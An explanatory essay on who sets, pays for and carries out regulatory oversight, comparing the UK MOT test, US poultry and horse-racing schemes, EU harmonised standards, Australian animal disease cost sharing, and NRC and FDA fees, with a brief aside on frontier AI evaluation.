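# Who Sets, Pays for and Carries Out Regulatory Oversight, from Animal Health to Frontier AI

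## The roles in an oversight regime

Regulatory oversight means checking whether products, animals, firms or people meet a standard, and acting when they do not. Someone has to set the standard and answer for it, someone has to pay for the checks, and someone has to carry them out. A single government department can do all of this, but more often several parties share it. For example, a ministry writes a rule on cattle disease, an accredited private veterinarian applies it on the farm, and the farmer pays. Governments and companies are now working out a similar division for the most capable AI systems, and specialised testing bodies examine some of these systems before release.

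### The MOT test

From the age of three, most cars in Great Britain need a yearly roadworthiness test, called the MOT after the former Ministry of Transport. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), an executive agency of the Department for Transport with about 4,900 staff, oversees the scheme. According to DVSA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), garages carried out more than 42.5 million tests on cars and other light vehicles in the year to March 2026.

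The state sets the standard. The Motor Vehicles (Tests) Regulations 1981 contain the legal requirements, and official inspection manuals give the technical details for each item. The manuals class each defect as dangerous, major or minor, and a car with a dangerous or major defect fails. DVSA's *A. Introduction* to its guide for test stations explains that the tester inspects the vehicle without dismantling it.

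DVSA staff may test cars, but commercial garages do most of the testing and some local councils do some of it. A garage that wants to test has to apply. Under *B. Authorised examiners*, another chapter of DVSA's guide, the applicant must be of good repute, and its premises, equipment and staff must meet the required standard. Once DVSA has authorised the business, it is fully responsible by law for the quality of the tests at its stations, including the work of every tester it employs.

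The motorist picks a garage and pays it for the MOT test. The government caps the fee at £54.85 for a car and £29.65 for a standard motorcycle, with no VAT, according to its page for vehicle owners, *Getting an MOT*. Garages may charge less if they still carry out the whole test. In August, Williams (2026) reported in *Independent Garage Association secures government meeting over MOT price demands* that the cap for cars had not changed since 2010. The Independent Garage Association wants it raised to £95, according to LBC's *Government called to raise MOT price cap from 'unsustainable' £54.85 to £95*. The Department for Transport said over the summer that it keeps the fee under constant review.

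These arrangements involve three distinct responsibilities. Lead responsibility is the power to set the standard and make the final decision under it, and the duty to answer for the result. Here the transport secretary holds it for the state, and DVSA acts on the secretary's behalf. The garage is legally responsible for its own tests, but lead responsibility stays with the state because DVSA can still change the instructions, re-examine the car or end the garage's authorisation.

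Funding responsibility is the duty to bear the cost of oversight, regardless of who hands the money to the inspector. In the MOT scheme, it falls mainly on the motorist. DVSA's *L. Accounts and fees* requires garages to buy test "slots" from the agency in advance and use one for each pass they record, but they have to cover that cost from what their customers pay.

Implementation responsibility is the duty to inspect or test and to report the findings. The garage has this responsibility and carries it out through a DVSA-approved tester.

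Roadworthiness testing does not have to be divided this way. In Northern Ireland a government agency does the testing itself. *Over 11,500 vehicles failed to attend for MOT* (2025), from the statistics agency NISRA, reports 266,924 vehicle tests by the Driver and Vehicle Agency between July and September 2025. Motorists still pay for the test, which cost £38 for a car in 2025 according to nidirect's *Vehicle test fees*. For lorries and buses in Great Britain, DVSA's own examiners do the testing, largely on premises that private operators provide. The state can therefore inspect vehicles itself on premises someone else owns, or leave inspection to others and still set the rules.

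### Seven tasks inside the three roles

The three roles are too broad to show where an inspection goes wrong, so it helps to split them into seven tasks: writing the standard, choosing the inspector, paying, collecting the evidence, judging it, enforcing the result and supervising the inspector.

The three roles do not include choosing the inspector, which two parties share in the MOT scheme. DVSA decides which garages may test, and the motorist chooses among them and can go elsewhere next year. If DVSA assigned each car to a garage instead, the garage would have much less reason to please the customer, even if the standard, the fee and the tester stayed the same.

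DVSA requires the same person to collect the evidence and judge it. The tester who records the result must personally make every pass-or-fail assessment. If a colleague looked at the brakes and the tester merely took their word for it, the brakes count as unexamined under DVSA's disciplinary code, *Appendix 8*. In other fields, one person takes samples or runs tests and another decides whether the results are good enough.

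The garage's judgement is not always final, but in practice the state has more power to correct a wrong fail than a wrong pass. If an owner appeals against a fail, DVSA may re-examine the car and add its own result to the car's history. If an owner challenges a pass, a DVSA examiner reinspects the car and reports any defects to the owner but, according to *Complain about an MOT*, the agency does not issue a new result or change the test history.

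Enforcement against motorists relies on the electronic record, which the licensing system checks when the owner taxes the vehicle and which the police can consult directly. Enforcement against garages is part of a separate task, supervising the inspector. DVSA gives each test station a risk rating, inspects its records and equipment, and may re-examine cars that the station has recently tested. A repeat inspection like this, done by someone else to check whether the first report was accurate, is called a back-check.

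Garages must also check their own testing. For a tester who does two or three tests a day, DVSA suggests that someone independent of the tester recheck about one test every two months, or roughly one in a hundred. DVSA aims to reach 90% of garages at least once every two years, though its interventions include education as well as enforcement visits.

### A conflict of interest can push either way

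Someone has a conflict of interest when their duty is to judge honestly but they stand to gain from one of the possible answers. The conflict comes from their position and exists whether or not they ever act on it. An MOT garage has at least two such interests, one in passing a vehicle and one in failing it.

A garage that both tests and repairs cars has an incentive to fail them, because a failure can bring it repair work. The cap on test fees does not cover repairs, which the garage bills in the usual way with the owner's consent. Motoring Research's *Car MOT failure costs rocket to record levels* put the average bill after a failure, including the test fee, at £332 for cars three to five years old and £425 for those six to eight years old. Those figures come from BookMyGarage, a booking platform that analysed invoices from its own partner garages, so they may not represent the whole trade.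 Even so, the repair is plainly worth several times the test. The retest rules strengthen the incentive because they tend to keep the repair with the garage that found the fault. A car that stays there for repair gets a free retest within ten working days, whereas an owner who takes it elsewhere may have to pay up to half the maximum fee on returning.

A garage also has an interest in passing the car. If it depends on servicing and annual tests, it wants customers to return, and an owner whose car has just failed can go elsewhere next year. Some garages also sell cars, and a fresh pass makes a car easier to sell. The most extreme case is fraud, such as the "ghost" MOT, in which the tester certifies a vehicle they have never seen.

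DVSA penalises testers for errors in both directions. A tester gets 40 points for missing a dangerous defect, 20 for missing a major one, and 20 for failing an item that has nothing wrong with it. On the normal scale, 20 points lead to advice at most, while a tester who reaches 100, counting earlier cases that are still live, can lose approval. The heaviest penalty, 500 points, normally stops the tester from testing and applies to fraud, whether the false result is a pass or a fail. But the examples that name a motive concern passes: taking a bribe for one, or improperly passing a vehicle that the garage operates or wants to sell.

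Each year, DVSA examiners retest a random sample of cars at the stations that tested them, to measure how often garages get the result wrong and in which direction. What Car?'s *MOT testers pass 2.9 million unroadworthy cars* gives the results for 2023-24, which the magazine obtained through a freedom of information request. The examiners retested 1,487 vehicles and disagreed with the garage on 13.7% of them. They would have failed 10.7% that the garage had passed, and passed 3.0% that the garage had failed. The article presents the 10.7% as a share of the cars that passed, but both figures are more likely shares of the whole sample, since they add up to 13.7%.

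Wrong passes also outnumbered wrong fails in each of the two previous surveys, by roughly five to one. The survey records errors but not motives, so it cannot show whether the wish for repeat custom outweighs the wish for repair work. Carelessness alone would produce a surplus of wrong passes, because a hurried tester will miss real faults far more often than invent imaginary ones. There are also many more passes than fails to get wrong. Motoring Research gives a national failure rate of 28.1%. If the sample failed at about that rate, roughly one fail in nine and one pass in seven were mistaken, which would make the two error rates much closer than the headline figures suggest.

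Wrongful failures and wrongful passes differ sharply in who has a reason to complain. The owner of a wrongly failed car faces a repair bill and so has a strong incentive to object, although appealing takes some effort. DVSA's *G. Vehicle presenters* gives the owner 14 working days to appeal, tells them to leave the car unrepaired, and warns that they may have to pay the full test fee, which DVSA refunds if the car then passes. Challenging a pass is free, but an owner who wanted a lenient pass will not challenge it, and other road users endangered by bad brakes have no right to. Delay also weakens the evidence, since DVSA thinks it unlikely that an examiner can assess a mechanical defect more than 28 days after the test.

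Detecting wrong passes therefore depends more heavily on supervision. DVSA's *How we're tackling MOT fraud* reports that the agency stops around 300 garages a year from testing and secured 32 successful prosecutions in 2024-25. In 2025-26, DVSA acted on 829 cases of the most serious fraud, dishonesty and negligence. It also piloted photographs at the test in 2024-25 and expanded them to more than 300 garages the following year. *Say cheese! MoT testers must now take a picture of every car* (Jervis, 2026) reported in August that testers nationwide must now photograph every car. A photograph can help to show that the car was at the garage, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone checked the brakes.

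### Delegation, accreditation, certification and AI evaluation

A regulator delegates when it gives some of its inspecting or approving work to someone else but keeps authority over that work. DVSA does this when it authorises a garage to test vehicles, and it can withdraw that authorisation.

Accreditation is formal recognition that an inspector or certifier is competent to do specified work. DVSA's vetting of garages and testers serves this purpose in the MOT scheme, although in many other fields a separate accreditation body does the vetting.

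Certification is a statement by an inspector or certifier that a particular product, animal, process or firm meets a standard. An MOT pass, for example, covers only the testable items at the time of the test and is not evidence of their condition a week later.

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before its release. The evaluator, the body or team that does the testing, might give the model hacking tasks to measure its capabilities, examine how it behaves when it has a goal and some freedom to act, and try to bypass its safeguards against misuse.

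Overseeing an AI model involves the same seven tasks as overseeing a car, though different actors may perform them. For the MOT test, the tasks are allocated as follows.

| Task | State (DVSA, Department for Transport, police) | Garage and its tester | Motorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Issues the regulations and inspection manuals | None | None |
| Choosing the inspector | Authorises garages and approves testers | Appoints its testers | Picks a garage |
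| Paying | Caps the fee | Pays DVSA for each pass recorded | Pays up to £54.85 for a car |
| Collecting evidence | Re-examines some cars | Inspects the car | Presents the car |
| Judging it | Decides appeals against a fail | Passes or fails the car | May appeal or complain |
| Enforcing the result | Checks the record at taxation and on the road | None | Must keep the car tested and roadworthy |
| Supervising the inspector | Visits, back-checks, disciplines | Rechecks a sample of its own tests | May watch the test |

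## Who sets the standard and answers for it

The state clearly leads the MOT scheme, but it is harder to tell who leads when industry delegates vote on a standard or a private company writes it. A useful test is who can overrule the others when they disagree. That party leads, even if another does nearly all the work.

### What the lead consists of

Lead responsibility includes choosing the acceptable level of risk, writing the test that measures it, and making the final decision in a disputed case. The acceptable level is rarely zero. For example, a car with only minor defects passes its MOT.

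Whoever writes the test also partly sets the level of risk. Suppose a farmer may sell birds as disease-free if 30 birds, picked at random from a large flock, test negative. The choice of 30 determines which infections the scheme will usually miss. If the test never errs and 10% of the flock is infected, the chance that all 30 birds are healthy is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the farmer will almost certainly find the disease. If only 1% is infected, the chance is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, and the farmer will probably miss it.

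A statistician who works out those odds supplies expertise. She can say what a sample of 30 will catch, but someone else must decide whether that is good enough. Drafting is also separate from leading if someone else can reject or change the draft. A coordinator brings the parties together and keeps them to a timetable, but cannot settle their disagreements. Any of these people can end up leading in practice if the official with the final say never uses it.

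### Poultry: the industry votes and the government issues

The National Poultry Improvement Plan is a US program for keeping certain diseases out of breeding flocks and hatcheries. It began in 1935 as a campaign against pullorum disease, a bacterial infection that hens pass to their chicks through the egg. The federal government, the states and the industry run it together. Joining is voluntary, but producers who don't join may find it harder to ship eggs and chicks to other states.

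Every two years, delegates from the participating states vote on changes to the plan, including its disease standards. Participating producers in each state elect the delegates, so the people who must meet the standards have a large say in them. Legally, however, the vote is a recommendation. Under the plan's regulations, the Department of Agriculture can approve or reject what the delegates adopt, and the regulations change only when it issues the new text.

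The department has the lead because the delegates cannot overrule its refusal. It can also use its powers over animal disease without the delegates' consent. It has less practical power to impose an unpopular standard through the plan, because the plan is voluntary and producers can leave.

### EU product law: a veto without the power to rewrite

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only general "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to private standards bodies. For example, the machinery law requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts, and a standard gives the distance in millimetres between a guard and the hazard. The EU's AI Act uses the same method.

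The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks one or more of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard. These bodies' technical committees draw heavily on experts from industry. If the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard gains legal effect as a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a product made to it meets the requirements it covers. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standard, but if they don't, they must show another way that the product complies.

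The Commission can refuse to publish the reference to a standard, publish it with restrictions or withdraw it later. A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, which the Commission must decide on. But the Commission cannot edit the standard, and the standards bodies can turn down its request to write one. Some newer laws, including the Machinery Regulation of 2023, let the Commission write its own specifications in certain cases where no adequate standard is available.

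The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, partly because the Commission controls the process. Formally, then, a public body leads. But the committee that sets a guard's measurements has to decide how wide a range of body sizes the guard should protect, and if the Commission approved every draft without examining such choices, it would leave them to the committee.

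### Horse racing: a private author with a federal supervisor

Individual states used to regulate American thoroughbred racing. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 introduced national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety, and assigned a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write them. Judge Duncan (2026) describes the procedure in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, an opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. The Authority sends each proposed rule to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. The FTC publishes the proposal for comment and has 60 days to decide, and no rule takes effect without its approval.

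The industry pays for the scheme. A state racing commission can pass on the fees, or the Authority can charge racing participants directly, in which case the state may not levy its own taxes or fees for a racing programme. The Authority originally weighted its charges by prize money. Churchill Downs, the racetrack company, challenged that formula after it was billed roughly $2 million. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a federal district court found the formula arbitrary in April 2026, and the Authority has since switched to charging per start.

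Under the original Act, the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the Act and with rules it had already approved. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view. The Authority, a private body, therefore largely decided the content of the rules, even though they had federal approval.

In November 2022, the Fifth Circuit held this arrangement unconstitutional under the private nondelegation doctrine, which allows a private body to exercise government power only if it is subordinate to a public agency. Congress quickly amended the Act to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The FTC now has the final say over the rules and can overrule the Authority because it prefers a different policy.

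The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objects that the Authority's rules remain just as binding as before unless the FTC chooses to act. The racing associations that brought the case similarly complained that a bad rule could apply while the FTC was working on a replacement. Duncan answers that the FTC could postpone a rule's effective date. So the FTC has the legal power to lead, but it would need the staff and the will to use it.

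| | Poultry plan | EU harmonised standards | US horse racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes or adopts the proposal | Delegates from participating states | Private standards bodies | The Authority |
| Who approves it | Department of Agriculture | European Commission | FTC |
| Can the public body refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the proposal is inconsistent with the Act or with rules the FTC has approved |
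| Can it substitute its own rule? | Yes, but producers can leave the plan | Only where the product law allows it | Yes, since the amendment |
| Can the private side overrule it? | No | No | No |

### The argument for a public lead

The argument that public bodies should keep the lead in setting standards starts from the premise that acceptable risk is a value judgement. A veterinarian can estimate how many more horses will break down if trainers may give a painkiller closer to race day, but she cannot show by science alone how many breakdowns are worth the benefit to owners and bettors. The premise is weaker for some technical standards, such as the spacing of the pins on a plug, which matters mainly because everyone should use the same spacing.

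The next premise is that the decision binds people who did not consent to it. Horse racing complicates this because owners and trainers must agree to the Authority's rules to take part. But anyone who refuses cannot race thoroughbreds under the scheme, and FBT Gibbons reports that courts have yet to resolve whether such agreement is knowing and voluntary. Poultry producers consent more freely because they can stay out of the plan, though their neighbours, whose flocks may catch the same diseases, do not have that choice.

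The last premise is that anyone who makes a value judgement for people who have not consented should have to answer to them. A government agency answers to elected politicians and the courts, however imperfectly. The Authority's own nominating committee selects its directors, and only a two-thirds vote of the board can remove them. The FTC has no part in either decision. If all three premises hold, someone publicly accountable should set the level of risk and have the final say.

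This concern is separate from self-interest, because a board with no money at stake can still make a value judgement that the people it affects have no way to reverse. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court objected to letting businesses regulate others whose interests might conflict with theirs. The racing associations made the same complaint against the Authority and lost. Duncan pointed to provisions in the Act that keep people with a financial interest in the regulated horses off the board, and agreed with the trial judge that the associations had not proved self-dealing.

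A serious objection is that regulators often lack the knowledge to set a good standard. The FTC mainly handles matters such as misleading advertising and mergers, and its officials may know little about equine medicine. If they set a drug limit badly, their accountability to Congress will not help a horse that has already been injured. On this view, the people who understand the risk should set the standard.

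People who want a public agency to lead can reply that the experts' knowledge is a reason to let them draft the standard while the agency keeps the power to approve it. The experts propose a limit and explain what it would achieve, and the agency accepts it, rejects it or asks for another. All three regimes attempt something like this.

The reply works only if approval is a real decision. The horseshoe episode shows that it can fail to be one when the law prevents the agency from considering the merits. Amending the law removed that obstacle but did not give the FTC veterinary expertise. The agency needs enough expertise to question a draft, or advisers who do not work for the drafter. The Department of Agriculture is better placed, since it employs veterinarians and runs disease programmes itself. The European Commission uses contracted consultants to assess draft standards.

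### Who controls enforcement?

A private body may decide whom to investigate and punish even if a public agency controls the rules. US courts disagree about whether the horse-racing scheme leaves the Authority too much of that power.

The Authority can issue subpoenas, impose fines and suspensions, and sue for an injunction. It must contract out doping and medication cases, and it has chosen a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, to investigate them, bring charges and handle their adjudication. A person who is penalized can ask an administrative law judge, and then the FTC, to consider the case afresh. The penalty applies in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

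These powers have serious consequences for individuals. Duncan describes a veterinarian who left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Investigators searched the trailer, and he was fined $5,000 and banned for 14 months, although he had bought the substance long before it was prohibited and had not tried to use it on a horse. An administrative law judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to review it. By June 2026, the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

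The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, whose territory includes Kentucky and Ohio, upheld the scheme in 2023. It reasoned that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to control enforcement, for example by forbidding overbroad subpoenas. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in June 2024. The following month, the Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rulemaking procedure but struck down the enforcement powers, and the Eighth Circuit then sided with the Sixth. In October 2024, the Supreme Court put the Fifth Circuit's decision on hold while it considered whether to take the case (*Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*, 2024).

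The Supreme Court did not rule on the Act at that point, but on 27 June 2025 it decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company managed the fund and prepared the financial projections that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to set telecom companies' contributions. The Court approved the arrangement because the company was subordinate to the FCC. The company made no policy and was, in the Court's words, "just doing arithmetic". The FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its projections before they took effect.

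Three days later, the Court set aside the horse-racing judgments from all three circuits and told the lower courts to reconsider them in light of that decision. It also withdrew its June 2024 refusal to hear the Sixth Circuit case (SCOTUSblog, *Oklahoma v. United States*). The orders left the Act in force, and the Authority said in HISA (2025) that it remained fully operational.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again on 17 December 2025, relying partly on the FTC's power to reconsider penalties. The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 11 June 2026. Both courts accept that a private enforcer must be subordinate to a public agency, but they disagree about how early in a case the agency must be able to intervene.

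In the Fifth Circuit's view, the FTC reviews fines too late. By then the private enforcers have searched the premises and brought the charge, and if the accused settles, the FTC may never examine the case. Duncan compares this to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and ticket them, with the police reviewing only the fines. He adds that the FTC has no role when the Authority sues for an injunction. He also rejects the Sixth Circuit's argument about rulemaking, because Congress assigned the enforcement powers by statute and an agency cannot reassign them by rule.

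He contrasts the Authority with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices US stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate and sue stockbrokers itself, take over enforcement from FINRA and remove FINRA's directors. The FTC has none of these powers in horse racing. It can overrule the Authority on rules and on penalties that someone appeals, but not on whom to investigate or when to sue. Lead responsibility in horse racing is therefore split, whichever court is right about the Constitution.

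The Fifth Circuit suspended its June ruling, so the Act remains in force in most racing states. FBT Gibbons lists Louisiana and West Virginia as exceptions. According to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, Texas has stayed outside the scheme and cannot send its race broadcasts to other states, while a court injunction allows Louisiana to keep sending its own. The Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by July.

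Oklahoma and the other challengers asked the Supreme Court on 15 May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to the docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). The federal government responded on 28 August. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC, a relationship the Fifth Circuit says does not exist in enforcement.

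## Who bears the cost and how the money reaches the inspector

Churchill Downs went to court over the formula that the horse-racing Authority used to divide its costs. The industry would have paid for the scheme under any formula, so the dispute was about the amount. "Who pays?" covers four separate questions: who ultimately bears the cost, how the money reaches the inspector, who sets the amount, and whether the payer also chooses the inspector.

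Whoever pays for oversight may recover the money from someone else, as MOT garages do with the cost of their test slots. How much a firm can pass on depends on its market. A farmer who sells at the world price will absorb most of an inspection fee, while a company with few competitors may recover nearly all of it from customers.

The payment channel is how money reaches the inspector, whether directly from the regulated party, through the regulator, or from a common fund. The amount matters because a fee set too low leads to hurried inspections. With the cap on MOT fees frozen, a garage whose wages and rent have risen must either spend less time on each test or rely more on income from repairs.

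Two regimes can charge the same party for inspections and still give inspectors opposite incentives. A meat plant that spends about $2,000 a year on hygiene inspections might hire a private inspector whom it can replace the next year, which gives her a financial reason to find few problems. If the regulator instead assigns one of its own inspectors, bills the plant by the hour and keeps the money, the plant cannot dismiss him, and the regulator earns more because each problem he looks into lengthens the inspection. A flat fee, owed to the regulator whatever the inspector finds, would remove most of both incentives.

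### Five ways of paying

General taxation suits oversight that benefits everyone. A country's freedom from rabies is close to what economists call a public good, something that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. Taxation also frees the inspector from depending on the firms it inspects for money, which is one attraction of public funding for bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, the government's tester of frontier models. However, inspectors must compete with hospitals and schools for funding, and a government may cut their budget after a few years without a serious incident. Taxpayers also subsidise the firms that create the risk.

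Fees paid to a regulator avoid that subsidy. They follow the "polluter pays" principle, under which whoever creates a risk pays to control it. They can also give the regulator a steadier budget that grows with its workload. But a large fee can keep small firms out of the market, and a regulator that needs the industry's money may start treating the industry as its customer.

With a levy, many firms pay into a common fund according to a formula, and the fund pays for whatever oversight is needed. This prevents any single firm from rewarding a lenient inspector. The US audit regulator, for example, gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers. But a careful firm may pay as much as a careless one, and firms will fight over the formula.

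Direct payment to the inspector needs little public money, and private inspectors can expand where there is demand. Direct payment is most dangerous when the payer also picks the inspector. Researchers tested this arrangement in a field experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

The people who rely on an inspection can also pay for it. A home buyer who hires a surveyor wants to know if the roof is rotten. But if five people bid for the same house, they may pay for five surveys, or four may wait for the fifth to pay for one and then try to learn the result. In a market with millions of buyers, each has too little at stake to commission an inspection. Buyers also have little reason to pay for checks that protect only the neighbours.

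The "polluter pays" principle has another weakness when the regulator relies on the polluter to report the problem. A poultry farmer who finds dead birds and expects to be billed for the clean-up has a reason to bury them without reporting them.

### Australia's agreement on animal disease outbreaks

Australia tries to avoid this by compensating the farmer and sharing the cost of the response among those who benefit from it. According to Animal Health Australia's *Emergency Animal Disease Response Agreement FAQs* (2016), the agreement is a contract, ratified in March 2002, that now legally binds the federal government, all state and territory governments and 14 national livestock bodies. Animal Health Australia, a company whose members include these governments and industries, administers it. The agreement covers emergencies rather than routine inspection, but it sets out who leads, who pays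 and who does the work.

Animal Health Australia's current *Government and Livestock Industry Cost Sharing Deed* (2026) sorts diseases into four categories by who benefits from eradicating them. Category 1 diseases mainly threaten human health or the environment, so governments pay the full cost. Category 2 diseases could cause major national losses in trade and production, and some also endanger people. Category 3 diseases have more moderate national effects and pose little or no risk to human health. Category 4 diseases mainly reduce farm output, so the industry pays most of the cost.

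The federal government pays half of the government share, and the states and territories divide the other half. In a Category 2 outbreak with AUD 10 million of shareable costs, governments would pay 80%, or AUD 8 million, and the federal government would pay AUD 4 million of that. The same calculation gives the following split for each category.

| Category | Examples | Government : industry | Federal government | States and territories | Industry |
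|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rabies, Nipah virus | 100 : 0 | AUD 5m | AUD 5m | AUD 0 |
| 2 | Foot-and-mouth disease, brucellosis | 80 : 20 | AUD 4m | AUD 4m | AUD 2m |
| 3 | African swine fever, lumpy skin disease | 50 : 50 | AUD 2.5m | AUD 2.5m | AUD 5m |
| 4 | Equine influenza, sheep scab | 20 : 80 | AUD 1m | AUD 1m | AUD 8m |

When a disease affects several species, the industries usually split their share of the cost in proportion to the value of each industry's production, multiplied by a weight for how much the disease matters to that industry. For foot-and-mouth disease, the weights are 50% for cattle, 30% for sheep and goats and 20% for pigs. If the three industries produced AUD 20 billion, 10 billion and 2 billion a year, the weighted values would be AUD 10 billion, 3 billion and 0.4 billion. Cattle producers would then pay about 75% of the AUD 2 million in the table, sheep and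 goat producers 22% and pig producers 3%.

These shares apply only to the costs listed in Animal Health Australia's *EADRA cost sharing*: extra staff, operating expenses, essential equipment and compensation for destroyed animals and property. It excludes vehicles, buildings, each party's routine work and indirect losses such as lost income. An industry that owes nothing for a Category 1 response can therefore still lose a great deal, because farmers are compensated for the value of destroyed animals but not for the income they lose during the months their sheds are empty.

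The agreement also uses money to encourage early reporting. Its stated aim is that compensation should leave nobody better or worse off for having reported a disease, but compensation can fall short of this because it excludes lost income. If animals die of the disease before officials can destroy them, the cost of compensation can be shared only if an authorised officer finds no unreasonable delay in reporting the deaths. Governments must notify the national technical committee within 24 hours of learning of a suspected outbreak, and a government that is late may lose reimbursement unless the other parties accept that it acted appropriately.

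The chief veterinary officer of the affected state or territory drafts the response plan in consultation with that committee. A National Management Group, made up of the heads of the government departments and the presidents of the affected industry bodies, then decides whether to approve the plan and share its cost. It decides by consensus, meaning that no party taking an active part opposes the decision. The affected government carries out the plan under its own animal health law, with its own staff and any private veterinarians it hires.

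The consensus rule gives an industry that pays 20% the same veto over the shared plan as the governments that pay 80%. Industry has a good claim to some say, since it can stop a government from wasting its money. But an industry could also resist an expensive eradication campaign that would mostly benefit other people. The state could still use its legal powers to order a cull despite a veto, but it might have to pay for it alone.

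The agreement also limits what the parties must pay. The usual limit for a response is 1% of the affected industries' annual production value, or 2% for foot-and-mouth disease. For a Category 3 disease in an industry worth AUD 3 billion a year, the limit is AUD 30 million, and the industry is liable for half. If costs look likely to exceed the limit, the management group must decide whether to raise it, change the response or stop.

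Most of the industry money comes from levies set at zero until an outbreak. The federal government can pay an industry's share and recover it later, generally within ten years and with interest at the rate of inflation. Farmers therefore do not have to hold a large reserve, and the response can begin before the levy is collected. However, the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Biosecurity Levies* notes that some industry bodies that have signed this agreement or its counterpart for plant pests do not yet have an emergency levy.

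*Good governance of animal health systems and PPP* (2025), a case study of the Australian system, credits the agreement with more certain funding and a better chance of a rapid response. More certain funding follows fairly directly from a binding contract, but the effect on speed is harder to establish because nobody knows how quickly Australia would have responded without the agreement.

### Nuclear and drug-review fees

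The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The law requires it to recover approximately all of its budget through fees, less certain exclusions, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Its budget for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 was $971.5 million. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*, a summary of the final rule, lists exclusions of $152.6 million, which leaves $818.8 million to recover, or about 84% of the budget.

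Service fees, which pay for work such as reviewing a particular application, account for $188.2 million of the money, and annual fees on licence holders cover the remaining $630.6 million. The annual fee for an operating power reactor is $5.554 million, or $5.879 million with the charge for spent fuel storage and decommissioning.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges $337 an hour for its professional staff, but only $154 an hour for certain work for advanced reactor developers. A 10,000-hour review would cost $3.37 million at the full rate and $1.54 million at the reduced one. The final rule also introduced fixed caps on service fees, so applicants will know before they start the most they could owe.

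The NRC also bills by the hour, but it has less reason than the meat plant's regulator to prolong its work, because it cannot enlarge its budget just by billing more hours. Its annual fees make up whatever its service fees do not cover, so higher service fees mostly change which companies pay. Similarly, if a reactor closes, the other licence holders cover more of the common costs. Fee payers can still lobby Congress for a smaller or more accommodating regulator, but a single company cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes a decision.

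The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges companies that want to sell prescription drugs in the United States. For the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, an application that requires clinical data costs $4,600,753, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. That is 1.7% less than the year before, although the programme's base revenue rose almost 6%, to $1.515 billion. The fee can fall while revenue rises because the FDA starts with the revenue it needs, then divides the part that comes from application fees among the applications it expects.

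Companies also pay an annual fee for each approved product. The fee was $442,213 in the previous fiscal year, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing*. Different strengths of a drug can count as separate products, but companies pay at most five fees per application, according to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026).

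The company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot take the application to a more lenient American agency. In these respects, the arrangement is much safer than letting the company hire its own reviewer. But Congress has to renew the fee law every five years, and the current authority runs through September 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review drugs.

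### Do the fees make drug approval less safe?

When Congress introduced the fees in 1992, critics objected that they would make the FDA too dependent on drug companies, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts. The fees came with target times for reviews. After a revision in 1997, the FDA aimed to decide on standard applications within 10 months and on priority ones within six.

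Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested the effect of these deadlines in a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using approval times for all the new molecular entities (roughly, drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs that received additional time, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter and his colleagues attribute the difference to reviewers hurrying to finish on time and missing problems that a longer review might have caught.

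Risky drugs may take longer to review and so pile up near the deadline, but that would not fully explain the results. Drugs approved after the deadline should then have done at least as badly, and they did better. The FDA did not accept the study's conclusion, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported at the time that the agency was preparing a rebuttal.

Even if the result is right, it does not show that industry money bought approvals. Companies paid under the same fee system whether the FDA decided just before the deadline or after it, so the comparison isolates the effect of the deadline, not the fee. A regulator funded entirely by taxes could rush its work in the same way if Congress gave it the same deadlines. The study also does not compare the harm from later safety problems with the harm to patients who would have waited longer for a useful drug.

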